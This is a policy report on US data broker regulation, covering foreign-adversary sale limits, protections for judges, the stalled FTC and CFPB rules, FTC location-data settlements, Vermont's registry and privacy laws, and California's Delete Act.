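Suppose a broker has bought a month of location records for 5,000 phones, including Jane Doe's, from the maker of a weather app. The table shows who could buy the file from the broker or directly from the app's maker.

| Seller | Buyer | 2024 act | Justice Department rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker | American-owned company in Ohio | Allowed | Allowed |
| Broker | Company based in Shanghai | Banned | Banned |
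| Broker | Shanghai company's subsidiary, organized only in the US | Banned | Usually allowed |
| App maker | Company based in Shanghai | Allowed | Banned |
| App maker | Shanghai company's subsidiary, organized only in the US | Allowed | Usually allowed |

The subsidiary can usually buy the file under the Justice Department's rule because the rule treats a company organized solely under American law as American, whoever owns it. The department can still designate such a company as off limits, and the subsidiary would break the rule if it sold the file to its parent. But the 2024 act and the rule together let the app's maker sell records of 5,000 Americans' movements to a Chinese-owned company in the United States. Neither measure stops the Ohio company from buying records of Jane's movements, whether for advertising or to investigate her.

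If the file covered only 800 phones, the rule would not apply unless the file included sensitive government sites, but the act would still bar the broker from selling it to either Chinese-owned buyer.

### Resale and enforcement

A Chinese agency could avoid both measures by using an intermediary. A broker might sell the file to a marketing company in Singapore with no Chinese owners, which could then sell it to a buyer in Shanghai. Sherman objected that the 2024 act did not address such resale, but the Justice Department's rule requires American sellers to make foreign buyers agree by contract not to resell the data to the six countries. Sellers must report known or suspected violations within 14 days.

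That promise should deter an ordinary company that values its American suppliers. It will do much less to stop a front company, which can sign the contract and resell the data without telling the broker. Sherman preferred to restrict or ban sales of sensitive data to anyone, because the FTC could then act without discovering who was behind the buyer. That would also affect domestic buyers, whose interests have made broader bills hard to pass.

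Enforcement has been slow. The FTC's first widely reported step under the act came in February 2026, when it wrote to 13 companies that had offered information on whether people were in the armed forces. The agency warned them about penalties but added that receiving the letter did not mean a company had broken the law (FTC, 2026).

Lawyers disagree about how active the Justice Department has been. *Act before the notice arrives* (Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz, 2026) tells companies that "enforcement is active" but does not name a government case. Licata, a former official who helped run the program, wrote the same month that it had "largely remained inert" since the department published its guidance in April 2025, and that the department had yet to bring its first civil cases. The department had estimated that the program needed about $15 million a year, but the administration's 2027 budget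 request included nothing for it. Both sources have an interest in how enforcement is described, since Anderson's firm sells legal advice on such rules and Licata wants the program to survive. The missing cases and funding support Licata's account.

Private lawyers have also used the rule in wiretap lawsuits, even though it gives individuals no right to sue. Federal wiretap law normally allows a company to intercept a communication if one party consents, but not if the purpose is to commit a crime or certain other wrongs. Plaintiffs argue that companies lose this exception when they intercept browsing data to send it abroad in violation of the rule. In June 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let one such case, against the advertising company Index Exchange, go forward.

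California's registry may also help federal investigators. Licata reports that 33 brokers told the state they had sold data to, or shared it with, governments or companies from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea in 2025. Some of those deals may have been legal, but investigators now have a list of companies to question.

The 2024 act is more secure than the rule because only Congress can repeal it. A president could cancel the executive order behind the rule or decline to enforce the rule. Licata wants Congress to write the program into law.

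### Protection for judges

In July 2020 a lawyer shot and killed Daniel Anderl, the 20-year-old son of federal judge Esther Salas, and wounded her husband at their New Jersey home. In December 2022 Congress attached the Daniel Anderl Judicial Security and Privacy Act to the defense bill. The act bars data brokers from knowingly selling the home addresses and other personal details of federal judges and their close relatives. It also lets judges require websites to remove such information.

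Unlike the foreign adversaries act, this law restricts what brokers may sell to anyone, including American buyers. But it covers only a few thousand judges and their families, so brokers lose very little business. It does not cover state judges, although they face similar threats.

New Jersey's own statute, Daniel's Law, has led to a much larger legal fight because people can sue for damages under it. Atlas Data Privacy, which sues on behalf of people who have assigned it their claims, told the state's highest court in *Comment On The Third Circuit's Request To Answer Certified Questions* (2025) that more than 150 cases under the law were pending. The companies it sued argued that the law violates the First Amendment by restricting the publication of truthful information. A federal trial judge rejected that challenge in November 2024, and the companies appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal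 appeals court that covers New Jersey.

The Third Circuit unanimously asked the New Jersey Supreme Court to decide first whether a company could be liable without being at fault, according to New Jersey Globe's *Third Circuit tosses Daniel's Law fight to N.J. Supreme Court*. Under the strictest reading of Daniel's Law, a company that tried to honor a police officer's request but left her address online through a clerical error would still owe damages.

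On August 12, 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that people can recover their actual losses without proving anything about the company's state of mind. The ruling makes claims easier to win but puts the law at greater risk of being struck down. According to Klein Moynihan Turco, a law firm that advises companies on the statute, the Third Circuit had already noted that it might find liability without fault unconstitutional under any standard of review. That may be why the state attorney general's office, which is defending the law, disagreed with a decision that seemed to favor the people the law protects.

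The constitutional question then returned to the Third Circuit. Supporters of the law have a strong case that publishing a judge's home address adds little to public debate and can get someone killed. The companies' best argument is that even a worthwhile restriction on speech should not punish an honest mistake. If the court strikes down part of the law for that reason, New Jersey could probably repair it by requiring proof of negligence.

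### The bill to protect everyone

In 2025 Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, proposed extending the federal judges' protections to members of Congress and their staff. Wyden objected to lawmakers protecting only themselves. On September 29 he sought unanimous consent in the Senate to pass S. 2850, a bill that would have stopped data brokers from selling or trading the personal information of anyone in the United States, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Blocks Bill to Extend Privacy Protections Nationwide* (2025).

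Cruz, who now chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked it. The Congressional Record shows that he agreed with the aim but said Wyden's wording could keep police and parents from learning where convicted sex offenders live, and so undermine the state laws that require public notice. He offered to hold a hearing on wider protections.

Wyden then tried a narrower bill, S. 2851, for members of Congress and their staff, state and local officials, and survivors of domestic violence and sexual assault. Cruz objected again. He said it would add tens of thousands of people or more and the Senate should study the effects first. He also feared that another senator would object to a broader bill, leaving Congress with no protection.

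The warning about sex offenders is doubtful. Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute, a nonprofit, answered that federal law already requires a public registry with offenders' addresses, which Wyden's bill would leave intact. PYMNTS's *Bill to Extend Privacy Protections Given to Federal Officials to All Americans* (2025) quotes him as saying that the bill would also let police share information with people at risk and would exempt the press.

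Cruz had better grounds for wanting a hearing. Removing a few thousand judges from a people-search site barely changes its business, but removing everyone would end that business and could affect companies that use the same records to check identities or find debtors. Those effects deserve study, though they do not explain why abuse survivors, a much smaller group, also had to wait. Wyden accepted the offer of a hearing but told Cruz there should not be "a double standard in America". Both of Wyden's bills will expire on January 3, 2027, unless Congress enacts them first.

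## Regulation by agency: the FTC's commercial surveillance rule and the CFPB's data broker rule

An agency can restrict data brokers without waiting for Congress if an existing statute lets it write rules. The Justice Department did this for sales to foreign adversaries. Three other agencies tried to write rules for the domestic trade. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) finished a privacy rule for internet providers in 2016, the FTC began work on a commercial surveillance rule in 2022, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed in December 2024 to treat many brokers as credit reporting agencies. None of these efforts led to a rule that is now in force. The FTC's lawsuits against individual brokers have had more lasting results, though each result binds only the company sued.

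### Ninety-five questions and no rule

On August 11, 2022, three weeks after a House committee approved ADPPA, the FTC voted 3 to 2 to ask the public whether it should regulate commercial surveillance. Its notice, *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022), defined that term to cover nearly any collection, analysis or sale of consumer data, and counted workers and businesses as consumers.

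The FTC wanted a rule mainly because it usually cannot fine first offenders without one. At the time, a company that knowingly broke a rule could owe up to $46,517 per violation. The commission also pointed out that a court order cannot undo a breach, that privacy harms are hard to price, and that it had too few staff to pursue every offender.

The notice contained 95 questions and no draft rule. The commission asked, for example, whether companies should collect only the data needed for a service the person had requested, whether it should ban some practices even when people consent to them, and what would happen to free online services if it did.

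Congress had made the next steps slow. Under a 1975 law, the Magnuson-Moss Act, the FTC has to go through several stages, which EPIC's *FTC Rulemaking on Commercial Surveillance & Data Security* sets out:

1. **Advance notice.** The agency describes the problem and takes comments.
2. **Proposed rule.** It gives Congress 30 days' warning, publishes a text with an analysis of its effects, and shows that the practices it wants to ban are widespread.
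3. **Hearings.** If anyone asks, it holds hearings at which interested parties can cross-examine witnesses.
4. **Final rule.** The commissioners vote on a text and explain why each practice is unfair or deceptive and how the rule would affect the economy.

Companies can then challenge the rule in court. The commercial surveillance rule never got past the first stage.

The two Republican commissioners voted against starting the rulemaking. Noah Phillips called the notice "a naked power grab" that would turn the FTC into a legislature. He would have supported a rule on data security, but he objected that the notice included only six questions on that subject and none about how to define sensitive data. Christine Wilson feared that opponents of ADPPA would use the notice as an excuse to kill the bill. Her fear proved unfounded, since Pelosi and Cantwell held the bill back for other reasons.

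The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) also filed comments against the rule. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, told the commission to use its existing powers to prosecute bad actors, according to MediaPost's *Tech Industry Urges FTC To Avoid Privacy Rules, Touts Benefits Of Data*. Privacy and civil rights groups wanted a rule, and EPIC urged the commission to base it on data minimization.

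In the spring of 2024, sources told a reporter that the FTC would propose a rule within months, focused on data security and minimization (The Record's *FTC commercial surveillance rules could arrive within months, sources say*). In June, 30 groups wrote to the agency urging it to proceed (Fight for the Future (2024)). But the commission had still not proposed a rule when President Trump took office in January 2025. Two months later he fired the two remaining commissioners who had voted for the notice.

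The FTC does not appear to have formally withdrawn the project. Its *Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2025) still listed a "potential" rule on commercial surveillance, but its *Regulatory Agenda*, published in August 2026, leaves the rule out. The agency's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) describes it as "a cop on the beat for our markets" whose role is "not to make the rules". The statement also shows that public comments to the White House about regulations to rescind mentioned the unwritten surveillance rule.

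The slow procedure explains only part of this failure. Under the same procedure, the FTC took a little over two years to finish a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies, and that rule is still in effect. Phillips had supported starting that rulemaking. The surveillance notice covered most of the economy, so the FTC would have had to prove that more practices were widespread, and it faced more opponents. Within days of the notice, three lawyers at a firm that advises companies predicted in *The FTC's Privacy Rulemaking* (Hutnik, VanDruff and Burstein 2022) that any rule would take many years and could come after Lina Khan's term as FTC chair ended.

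Rushing the commercial surveillance rule would also have been risky. According to Orrick's *FTC revises three rules to conform with federal court decisions* (2026), appeals courts struck down two other Biden-era FTC rules, on subscriptions and car sales, because the agency had skipped procedural steps. A narrower proposal, perhaps limited to data security or the sale of location data, would have had a better chance of becoming law before January 2025.

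### Suing brokers one at a time

While the rule stalled, the FTC used its existing powers against companies that sold location data. Its main argument was that the sales were *unfair*. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, if consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and if the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. It is easy to show that consumers cannot reasonably avoid injury from brokers, because people cannot avoid a company they have never heard of. The dispute was over substantial injury, since most people whose location a broker sells never learn of any consequence.

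In August 2022 the FTC sued Kochava, an Idaho company, for selling data that could trace phones to places such as abortion clinics, churches and domestic violence shelters. In May 2023 the judge dismissed the complaint because the injuries it described were too hypothetical, but let the agency try again. The new complaint gave examples of harm from the sale of similar data by other companies. In February 2024 the judge accepted that these examples made harm from Kochava's sales likely, and that an invasion of privacy can itself be an injury.

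The two sides settled in May 2026, and the FTC's two remaining commissioners, both Republicans, approved the deal. That gives the legal theory some bipartisan support. But because the case settled, no trial court has ruled on the evidence and no appeals court has reviewed the theory, so another broker could still contest it.

The main orders differ in what they forbid:

| Company | Announced | What the FTC alleged | What the order forbids |
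|---|---|---|---|
| X-Mode | January 2024 | Sold raw location data that could reveal visits to sensitive places | Selling, sharing or using data about sensitive places |
| Gravy Analytics | December 2024 | Listed people who went to churches or breast cancer events | Selling, sharing or using such data, with exceptions for some national security and police purposes |
| Mobilewalla | December 2024 | Kept data from advertising auctions and sold it | Selling data about sensitive places, including private homes; keeping auction data for anything except taking part in the auctions |
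| Kochava | May 2026 | Sold data that could trace people to sensitive places | Selling or sharing data about sensitive places |

Kochava may still sell such data if it deals directly with the person, has their clear consent, and is providing a service they asked for. It must also check how its suppliers obtained the data, according to Proskauer's *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026).

Three former officials of the FTC and CFPB compare the X-Mode and Kochava orders in Yale Journal on Regulation's *FTC's Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement*. Kochava's order does not stop the company from using sensitive data internally, for example to decide which advertisements someone sees. Its list of sensitive places omits union offices, prisons, and organizations that serve immigrants or particular ethnic groups, all of which X-Mode's order covers. The article also counts schools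 and childcare centers among the omissions, but the order it quotes includes them. Unlike X-Mode's order, Kochava's also covers military bases and federal law enforcement buildings.

All these lists leave a larger gap. If Jane Doe stops at a clinic on her way to work, Kochava could not sell the record of the clinic visit, but it could sell the rest of her route if its supplier had her consent. A stalker could use that route to find her, for example by learning which coffee shop she visits every morning. The exceptions in the Gravy order also matter because Gravy's subsidiary Venntel sold location data to government agencies, the same trade that the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would restrict.

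Another broker could also start selling the data that X-Mode no longer sells, and the FTC would have to sue again. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson told an oversight hearing that the general ban is "not the ideally suited tool" for the modern data economy and urged Congress to pass a national privacy law (Kelley Drye's *FTC Oversight Hearing*).

### Treating brokers as credit bureaus

The CFPB had a more specific statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). Many brokers say the act does not apply to them because they sell data only for marketing. In December 2024 the bureau, then led by Rohit Chopra, proposed to treat certain facts about a person, including credit history, credit score, debt payments, and income, as consumer reports regardless of the buyer's purpose, because lenders typically rely on them.

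Suppose a broker's file on Jane says that she earns under $40,000, has fallen behind on her car payments, and owns a dog. The broker sells the file to a company that advertises debt settlement services.

- **Without the rule,** the broker can argue that the file is marketing data. Jane has no right under the FCRA to see it or to dispute the missed payments, even if they belong to the "Jane Dae" at her address.
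- **Under the proposal,** the income and payment records would have made the file a consumer report. The broker would have become a consumer reporting agency, with duties to keep the file accurate, show it to Jane and correct mistakes. It could not have sold the file for marketing at all.
- **If the file said only that Jane owned a dog,** its status would normally have stayed the same.

The bureau also wanted to cover *credit header data*, which means the name, address, Social Security number and similar details at the top of a credit report. Credit bureaus sell these details separately, and many companies use them to check identities and prevent fraud, according to American Banker's *CFPB kills proposal to rein in data brokers*. Under the proposal, a buyer would have needed a purpose that the FCRA permits. A bank checking Jane's identity for a loan application would have had one, but a people-search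 site would not. The warning about fraud was therefore strongest for companies that screen people who have not applied for anything.

The Consumer Data Industry Association (CDIA), which represents credit bureaus, opposed the proposed rule, and brokers objected that the FCRA did not cover them. EPIC and Consumer Reports supported it. On May 15, 2025, the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, withdrew the proposal along with two others from the last days of the Biden administration (Goodwin, *Busy Month for CFPB with Rules Rescinded and Guidance Withdrawn*, 2025).

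In the CFPB's withdrawal notice, *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (2025), Vought wrote that the bureau was revising its interpretation of the FCRA, that its policy goals had changed, and that commenters had questioned whether the act allowed such a rule. CDIA had made that argument in its own comments and welcomed the decision (CDIA (2025)). EPIC (2025) condemned it, arguing that the rule would only have clarified that many brokers already fall under the act, and no court ruled on the dispute.

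### Why rules are easier to undo than laws

The FCC's rule got further than the other two. In October 2016 the commission required internet providers to get customers' consent before using or selling sensitive data, such as browsing history and precise location. Providers objected that websites, which the FTC oversees, faced no such rule.

Republicans in Congress canceled the FCC's privacy rule for internet providers before its consent requirements took effect. They used the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which lets Congress overturn a recent rule by simple majorities in both chambers if the president signs the resolution. The Senate voted 50 to 48 and the House 215 to 205, and Trump signed the resolution in April 2017. Under the act, the FCC cannot issue a "substantially the same" rule unless a later law specifically authorizes it. The act does not define that phrase, so a new privacy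 rule would invite a lawsuit over how closely it resembled the old one.

A new administration can therefore stop an unfinished rule almost at will. The FTC took its project off a list, and the CFPB withdrew its rule with a two-page notice. A finished rule is harder to remove because an agency normally has to take public comments and give reasons that a court can review, but a Congress that agrees with the administration can cancel a recent rule quickly. Repealing a statute usually takes 60 votes in the Senate, so the requirement that stops most broker bills would also protect one that passed, though a president could still decline to enforce it.

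A future CFPB director could propose the data broker rule again, because Vought withdrew it before it was final. The FCC would first need Congress to pass a new law.

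## Vermont: the first registry in 2018 and the broader law vetoed in 2024

Federal agencies have not managed to keep a rule on data brokers in force, but states can pass their own laws. Vermont, with about 650,000 residents, passed the first state law on data brokers in 2018. It requires brokers to register but lets them go on selling data. In 2024 the legislature passed a much stronger privacy bill, but Governor Phil Scott, a Republican, vetoed it. In 2026 he signed a weaker one.

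### A defeat at the Supreme Court

Vermont had already lost a Supreme Court case over a limit on selling data. Companies such as IMS Health bought pharmacy records showing which doctors prescribed which drugs, without the patients' names. They sold reports on individual doctors to drug makers, whose sales representatives used them to plan their visits. In 2007 Vermont barred pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and drug makers from using them for marketing, unless the doctor agreed. Researchers and insurers could still obtain them.

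In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Court ruled 6 to 3 that the law violated the First Amendment. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that it singled out one kind of speech, marketing, and one group of speakers, drug makers. Vermont said the law protected doctors' privacy, but many other people could still get the records. Kennedy suggested that the state would have had a stronger case if it had allowed sales only in a few well-justified circumstances, as federal health privacy rules do. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, saw the law as ordinary business regulation.

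The ruling makes partial bans risky, and most bans that can pass a legislature are partial. A law that stops brokers from selling to advertisers but exempts banks, police and fraud checks looks somewhat like the one the Court rejected. Courts are more lenient with laws that require companies to publish plain facts about themselves, so a registry was the safer choice.

It is less clear that the ruling is why Vermont chose a registry. The Vermont Legislature's *Data Broker Committee Bill* (2018), a January draft, says "full-scale regulation" would be premature because lawmakers did not know who the brokers were, how many operated in the state or what they collected. A working group had reported to the legislature on the industry the month before, according to the Vermont Attorney General's Office's *Data Broker Reports* (2017). *Sorrell* may only have reinforced a decision that lawmakers would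 have made anyway.

### What the 2018 law requires

The Senate approved the bill unanimously, according to JD Supra's *In the Data Business* (2019). The Vermont Legislature's *H.764 (Act 171)* (2018) shows that it became law without Scott's signature on May 22, 2018.

The law defines a data broker as a business that knowingly collects personal information about people with whom it has no direct relationship, and sells or licenses it to others. Users, employees, investors, donors and past customers all count as having a direct relationship. A store could therefore keep collecting and selling data about a past customer without registering, and a weather app could do the same with its users' locations. The law does not exempt banks or credit bureaus, though many later proposals do, at least in part.

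Brokers register with the Secretary of State each year and pay $100. They report whether and how people can opt out, whether they check their buyers, how many security breaches they had in the past year, and how they handle data they know is about minors. Under the Vermont Legislature's *§ 2446. Annual registration*, a broker that fails to register owes $50 a day, up to $10,000 a year. Brokers must also meet security standards close to those of Massachusetts, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Nobody may acquire the data by fraud, or to stalk, harass, steal an identity or discriminate unlawfully.

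The 2018 law gives people no general right to see their files, delete them or stop their sale. A broker that refuses all opt-outs can comply by disclosing that.

About 120 companies registered in the first months of 2019. The list had grown to 283 by June 2026, according to *H.211 (Act 138)*, a fiscal note from the legislature's staff (Moore, 2026). Researchers have mainly used the registry to find brokers. The Duke team that bought data on American troops used it this way, but the list did not show which companies sold military data. Vermont did not ask brokers what types of data they sold, where they got it or who bought it.

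In 2025 the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer group, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation compared the state registries and found about 300 companies that had registered in another state but not in Vermont. Some may not meet Vermont's definition of a data broker, so they may not have broken the law. But the penalty for failing to register is capped at $10,000 a year, which gives a large broker little reason to check whether it has to.

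### H.121 and the right to sue

The attorney general's office and the House commerce committee spent years developing a broader bill, H.121, which would have covered businesses generally, as ADPPA would have nationally. It would have let companies collect only the data they needed to provide what a customer had requested, and banned them from selling sensitive data. The committee's chair, Michael Marcotte, was a Republican, and Monique Priestley, a first-term Democrat, was one of the bill's main authors. The House voted 139 to 3 for the bill, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024).

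The House version of H.121 let people sue, set damages at $1,000 and covered any organization with data on at least 6,500 consumers, so a company that mishandled the data of 6,500 people could have faced claims of $6.5 million. In the Senate, the economic development committee raised the threshold to 25,000 consumers and considered removing the right to sue. The committee's chair, Democrat Kesha Ram Hinsdale, had her own priority, a bill on social media design for minors. The House committee threatened to hold up that bill unless the Senate kept H.121 strong, according to VTDigger's *Disagreement and lobbying threaten passage of Vermont's landmark data privacy bill* (2024).

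The final text combined the two subjects and kept a much smaller right to sue. The Vermont Attorney General's Office's *Statement From Attorney General Clark on Governor’s Veto of H.121* (2024) lists most of its limits, and McDermott Will & Emery's *Mixing Things Up Like a Certain Ice Cream Maker* (2024) gives the dates:

- People could sue only companies that held data on at least 100,000 consumers.
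- The violation had to involve sensitive data, such as Social Security numbers or face scans.
- People could recover only their actual losses, with no fixed sum.
- Companies would generally have had 45 to 90 days to fix the problem first.
- The right would have lasted only from 2027 through 2029.

H.121 would have banned a large health app from selling a user's diabetes diagnosis to a broker, but to win damages the user would have had to trace the sale to the app and prove the resulting loss, which few people could do. If "consumers" meant Vermont residents, as it does in the broker law, the 100,000-consumer threshold was about 15 percent of the state's population and would have excluded nearly every local business.

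### The retailers' case

Some of Vermont's best-known companies opposed H.121, including the Vermont Country Store, Orvis, King Arthur Baking and Gardener's Supply. Jim Hall, who ran the Vermont Country Store, asked legislators to raise the 6,500 threshold and remove the right to sue. Ram Hinsdale feared that lawyers would target immigrant-owned shops and small nonprofits. She also defended targeted advertising, comparing it to a shopkeeper who notices someone looking at a dress in the window and goes out to talk to them.

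Christopher Curtis, of the attorney general's office, checked the privacy policies of the companies that had testified and found that several already seemed to comply with other states' laws. Ram Hinsdale answered that this was the companies' own point, since they could accept privacy rules but not lawsuits or vague terms that other states did not use.

That distinction is reasonable, because a company can follow a rule and still have to pay lawyers to prove it. New Jersey's experience with Daniel's Law shows how quickly claims can multiply when a statute sets fixed damages per violation. The argument was strong against the House version but weak against the final bill, which had no fixed damages and reached only the largest holders of data.

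The argument for matching other states is stronger. A retailer in a small state sells mostly to people elsewhere, so an unusual local rule costs it more relative to its sales there. But Attorney General Charity Clark pointed out that H.121 already mostly followed Connecticut's law and Vermont businesses had asked for some of the differences.

### The lobbying

Two weeks before the veto, Priestley (2024) wrote in the essay *Big Tech Tried to Kill My State's Privacy Bill* that the largest technology companies left most of the arguing against the bill to trade groups. Some lobbyists warned that the bill would "break the internet", and others that companies would stop doing business in the state. Priestley singled out the Connected Commerce Council, which presents itself as a voice for small business but takes money from large technology companies.

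Press reports support parts of this account. VTDigger found in state records that Airbnb had eight lobbyists in Vermont, Amazon seven, Microsoft six, Apple five, and Google and Meta four each. In all, they were more than 20 people, some of whom worked for several companies. The Connected Commerce Council hired four lobbyists on April 8, when the bill was in Ram Hinsdale's committee. Hall also chaired the American Catalog Mailers Association, a national trade group.

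Legislators in other states reported similar tactics. Representative Maggie O'Neil of Maine told a Vermont hearing that the retailer L.L. Bean had become a spokesperson in Maine for the bigger lobbying groups (EPIC's *State Lawmakers Testify About Industry Influence on Privacy Bills in Vermont Hearing*). Marcotte, the Republican chair, consulted legislators around the country and concluded that "the playbook is the same in every state" (Tech Policy Press' *Vermont Data Privacy Act Passed*).

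The number of lobbyists does not show what each of them worked on, and Airbnb also has an interest in rules on short-term rentals. The retailers were not merely speaking for technology companies, since they advertise online and feared lawsuits themselves. The timing of the opposition is more informative. House members had heard from companies for years and still passed the bill almost unanimously. Much of the opposition from local businesses came later, when the bill was in the Senate and there was less time to examine their claims.

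### The veto and the failed override

The legislature gave the bill final approval just after midnight on May 11, 2024. The main advertising trade groups wrote to Scott opposing it on May 22, as MediaPost's *Vermont Governor Vetoes Sweeping Privacy Bill* reported, and the technology trade groups NetChoice and TechNet asked him to veto it.

Scott (2024), in *H.121 Veto Letter*, gave three main reasons on June 13 for vetoing the bill. He wrote that its right to sue would make Vermont "a national outlier" that was more hostile to business than any other state. The rules on minors resembled a California law that a court had blocked, so Vermont could face an expensive First Amendment suit. The bill's unusual definitions would also burden small and mid-sized companies. Scott conceded that the right to sue was narrow, but said it was "generating significant fear" among small businesses. He urged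 the legislature to adopt Connecticut's privacy law instead.

Clark answered the next day that the bill did not cover small businesses, and suggested that Scott might be thinking of the earlier version with fixed damages. She also said that the state had revised the rules on minors in response to the California ruling, and that defending them in court would not cost her office extra. Clark was mostly correct about the right to sue, but Scott had the better argument for caution on the First Amendment. Vermont could have addressed that concern by dropping the rules on minors.

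On June 17 the House voted 128 to 17 to override the veto, but the Senate voted 14 to 15, six short of the 20 votes needed. LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024) shows that all seven Republicans present and eight Democrats voted to sustain the veto. If all eight Democrats had voted to override, supporters would have had 22 votes. The legislature overrode six other vetoes the same day, according to VTDigger's *Vermont Legislature overrides six vetoes in one day setting new record* (2024), so these Democrats were not simply reluctant to defy Scott.

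### Two more years, and a weaker law

Republicans gained enough seats in November 2024 to end the Democrats' two-thirds majorities, so any new bill needed Scott's acceptance. In 2025 the legislature passed the rules on minors as a separate law, but the two chambers could not agree on a general privacy bill. The Vermont Chamber of Commerce backed S.93, while Consumer Reports preferred S.71, which then had strong data minimization rules (Privacy Daily's *Consumer Groups Urges Vermont to Pass Stronger Privacy Bill Than Other States* (2025)). But by May the Senate had passed a version of S.71 that industry supported (Privacy Daily's *Vermont Proposed Daniels Law Held to 2026 Says Bills Author* (2025)). Priestley wanted to hold out for a stronger law and told New England Public Media (2025) that supporters needed help from Vermont businesses.

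Businesses mostly took the opposite position. More than 100 signed a letter in 2026 asking legislators to match neighboring states, according to the Vermont Chamber of Commerce's *Data Privacy* (2026). In *Letter of Response*, Priestley (2026) told an industry coalition that companies already had to follow stricter rules in California and Maryland.

S.71 passed at the end of May without a right to sue, and Scott signed it on June 16. It resembles the Connecticut law that Scott had asked for two years earlier. The table compares it with the vetoed bill.

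| | H.121 (vetoed in 2024) | S.71 (signed in 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Only what the person's request requires | Only what the company's disclosed purposes require |
| Sale of sensitive data | Banned | Allowed with consent |
| Private suits | Yes, with tight limits | None |
| Enforcement | Attorney general and individuals | Attorney general, who may give companies 60 days to fix a violation until mid-2029 |

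Priestley voted against S.71. EPIC and Consumer Reports asked senators to do the same, and EPIC (2026) called it "worse than passing nothing at all". Consumer Reports said afterward that industry had not compromised on any key issue in the law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* (2026) ranked the law among the broadest of the 23 state privacy laws. Both views can be right, because most of the other laws are weaker.

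The law should particularly help Vermonters deal with data brokers. From January 2028 it will cover any company that offers the data of at least 3,000 consumers for sale. A Vermonter could ask such a broker to delete her file and could get a list of the companies to which it had sold her data.

EPIC's claim that no law would be better than a weak one depends mostly on politics outside Vermont. It warned that lobbyists would cite weak state laws when asking Congress for a weak national one. Business witnesses did cite the state laws six days later, at the hearing on the SECURE Data Act. But holding out for a stronger bill also has a downside, and nothing in the 2024 or 2025 votes suggests that one was about to pass.

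### A registry with more in it

Scott signed H.211 on the same day as S.71. H.211 rewrites the 2018 broker law, effective January 1, 2027. The registration fee rises from $100 to $900, brokers must post a $20,000 bond, and the penalty for not registering becomes $200 a day with no cap. A broker that files materially false information owes a $25,000 penalty.

The Vermont Legislature's *An act relating to data brokers and personal information* (2026) will also require brokers to disclose much more in the registry. They must state whether they collect data such as precise locations, reproductive health data or immigration status, and whether in the past year they gave or sold data to foreign actors, the federal government, the police without a court order, or developers of generative AI. They must also tell people about breaches within 45 days, so Jane might learn from a notice that a company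 she had never heard of held her file.

Before handing over data, a broker will have to make a reasonable effort to verify who the buyer is and review what the buyer wants it for. The broker that sold military data to the Duke team without checking the team's identity would violate that rule if it sold Vermonters' data the same way.

The new text also changes the definition of a broker. The shoe store would now have to register if it sold data about Jane that it had collected outside her dealings with it. Other companies may no longer have to register, because the new text exempts publicly available information generally, while the old law exempted it only if it concerned a person's business or profession. A people-search site that relied entirely on property records might be one of them. If the site were large enough, S.71 would still let Jane see and delete its profile of her.

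An earlier version, the Vermont Legislature's *An act relating to data brokers and personal information* (2025), would have let people ask every broker to delete their data through a single request, as California does. The final act only requires the Secretary of State to study the idea and report by December 2028.

### The states that followed

After California created its own registry in 2019, Texas and Oregon followed in 2023. Both kept Vermont's basic design of annual registration without a right to deletion. Texas charges $300 a year and Oregon $600, and both cap the penalty for not registering at $10,000 a year, the same as Vermont's original limit. Unlike Vermont, they exempt banks and credit reporting, at least in part. Texas covers only companies that earn more than half their revenue from data they did not collect directly from people, or that earn money from such data on more than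 50,000 people.

Texas has enforced its data broker law more aggressively than one would expect from its modest penalties. In 2024 Attorney General Ken Paxton wrote to more than 100 companies that had apparently failed to register, and the state's 2025 suit against Allstate and Arity includes a claim under that law.

Two more states joined in 2026. Connecticut added a registry and other duties for brokers, which PYMNTS's *Connecticut vs. California's Data Broker Laws* (2026) described as a new compliance challenge for companies that handle consumer data. New Jersey went further and banned sales of sensitive data. Its law took effect in June, but regulators delayed registration and the fee until spring 2027, according to Law360's *NJ Delays Registry Aspect Of Newly Enacted Data Broker Law*. They also said they would consider complaints that the law is unclear when enforcing the ban.

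## California's Delete Act and its one-request deletion system

California copied Vermont's registry in 2019. In 2023 it passed the Delete Act, which lets residents tell every registered data broker to delete their data with one request. The legislature took the idea from the federal DELETE Act, which has never had a committee vote. Californians have been able to use the system since January 2026, and brokers have had to act on their requests since August 2026.

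### Laws made under threat of a ballot measure

Much of California's head start in privacy law came from ballot measures. In 1972 voters added a right to privacy to the state constitution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 362* (2023), an analysis of the Delete Act, quotes the official argument for that measure, in which supporters objected to governments and businesses "collecting and stockpiling unnecessary information about us".

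Californians can also propose laws by collecting signatures. In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, gathered more than 600,000 for a privacy measure. He offered to withdraw the measure if the legislature passed a privacy law by June 28, the withdrawal deadline. Legislators passed the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) that day without a no vote, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it.

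Companies had good reasons to prefer the legislature's bill to Mactaggart's ballot measure, which would probably have become law if the legislature had done nothing. The bill let people sue only over data breaches, while the measure would have let them sue over other violations too. Legislators can also amend their own statutes, but they generally cannot change a law that voters have passed unless the law itself allows it.

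In 2020 Mactaggart returned with Proposition 24, which about 56 percent of voters approved. It strengthened the CCPA and created the California Privacy Protection Agency, which now calls itself CalPrivacy. Legislators can amend Proposition 24 by majority vote, but only in ways that further its purposes, so lobbyists cannot easily persuade them to weaken it.

Congress never faces pressure from a ballot measure, because the United States has no national ones. Opponents of a federal privacy bill win if Congress does nothing, whereas in 2018 delay would probably have hurt California's companies more than the compromise did.

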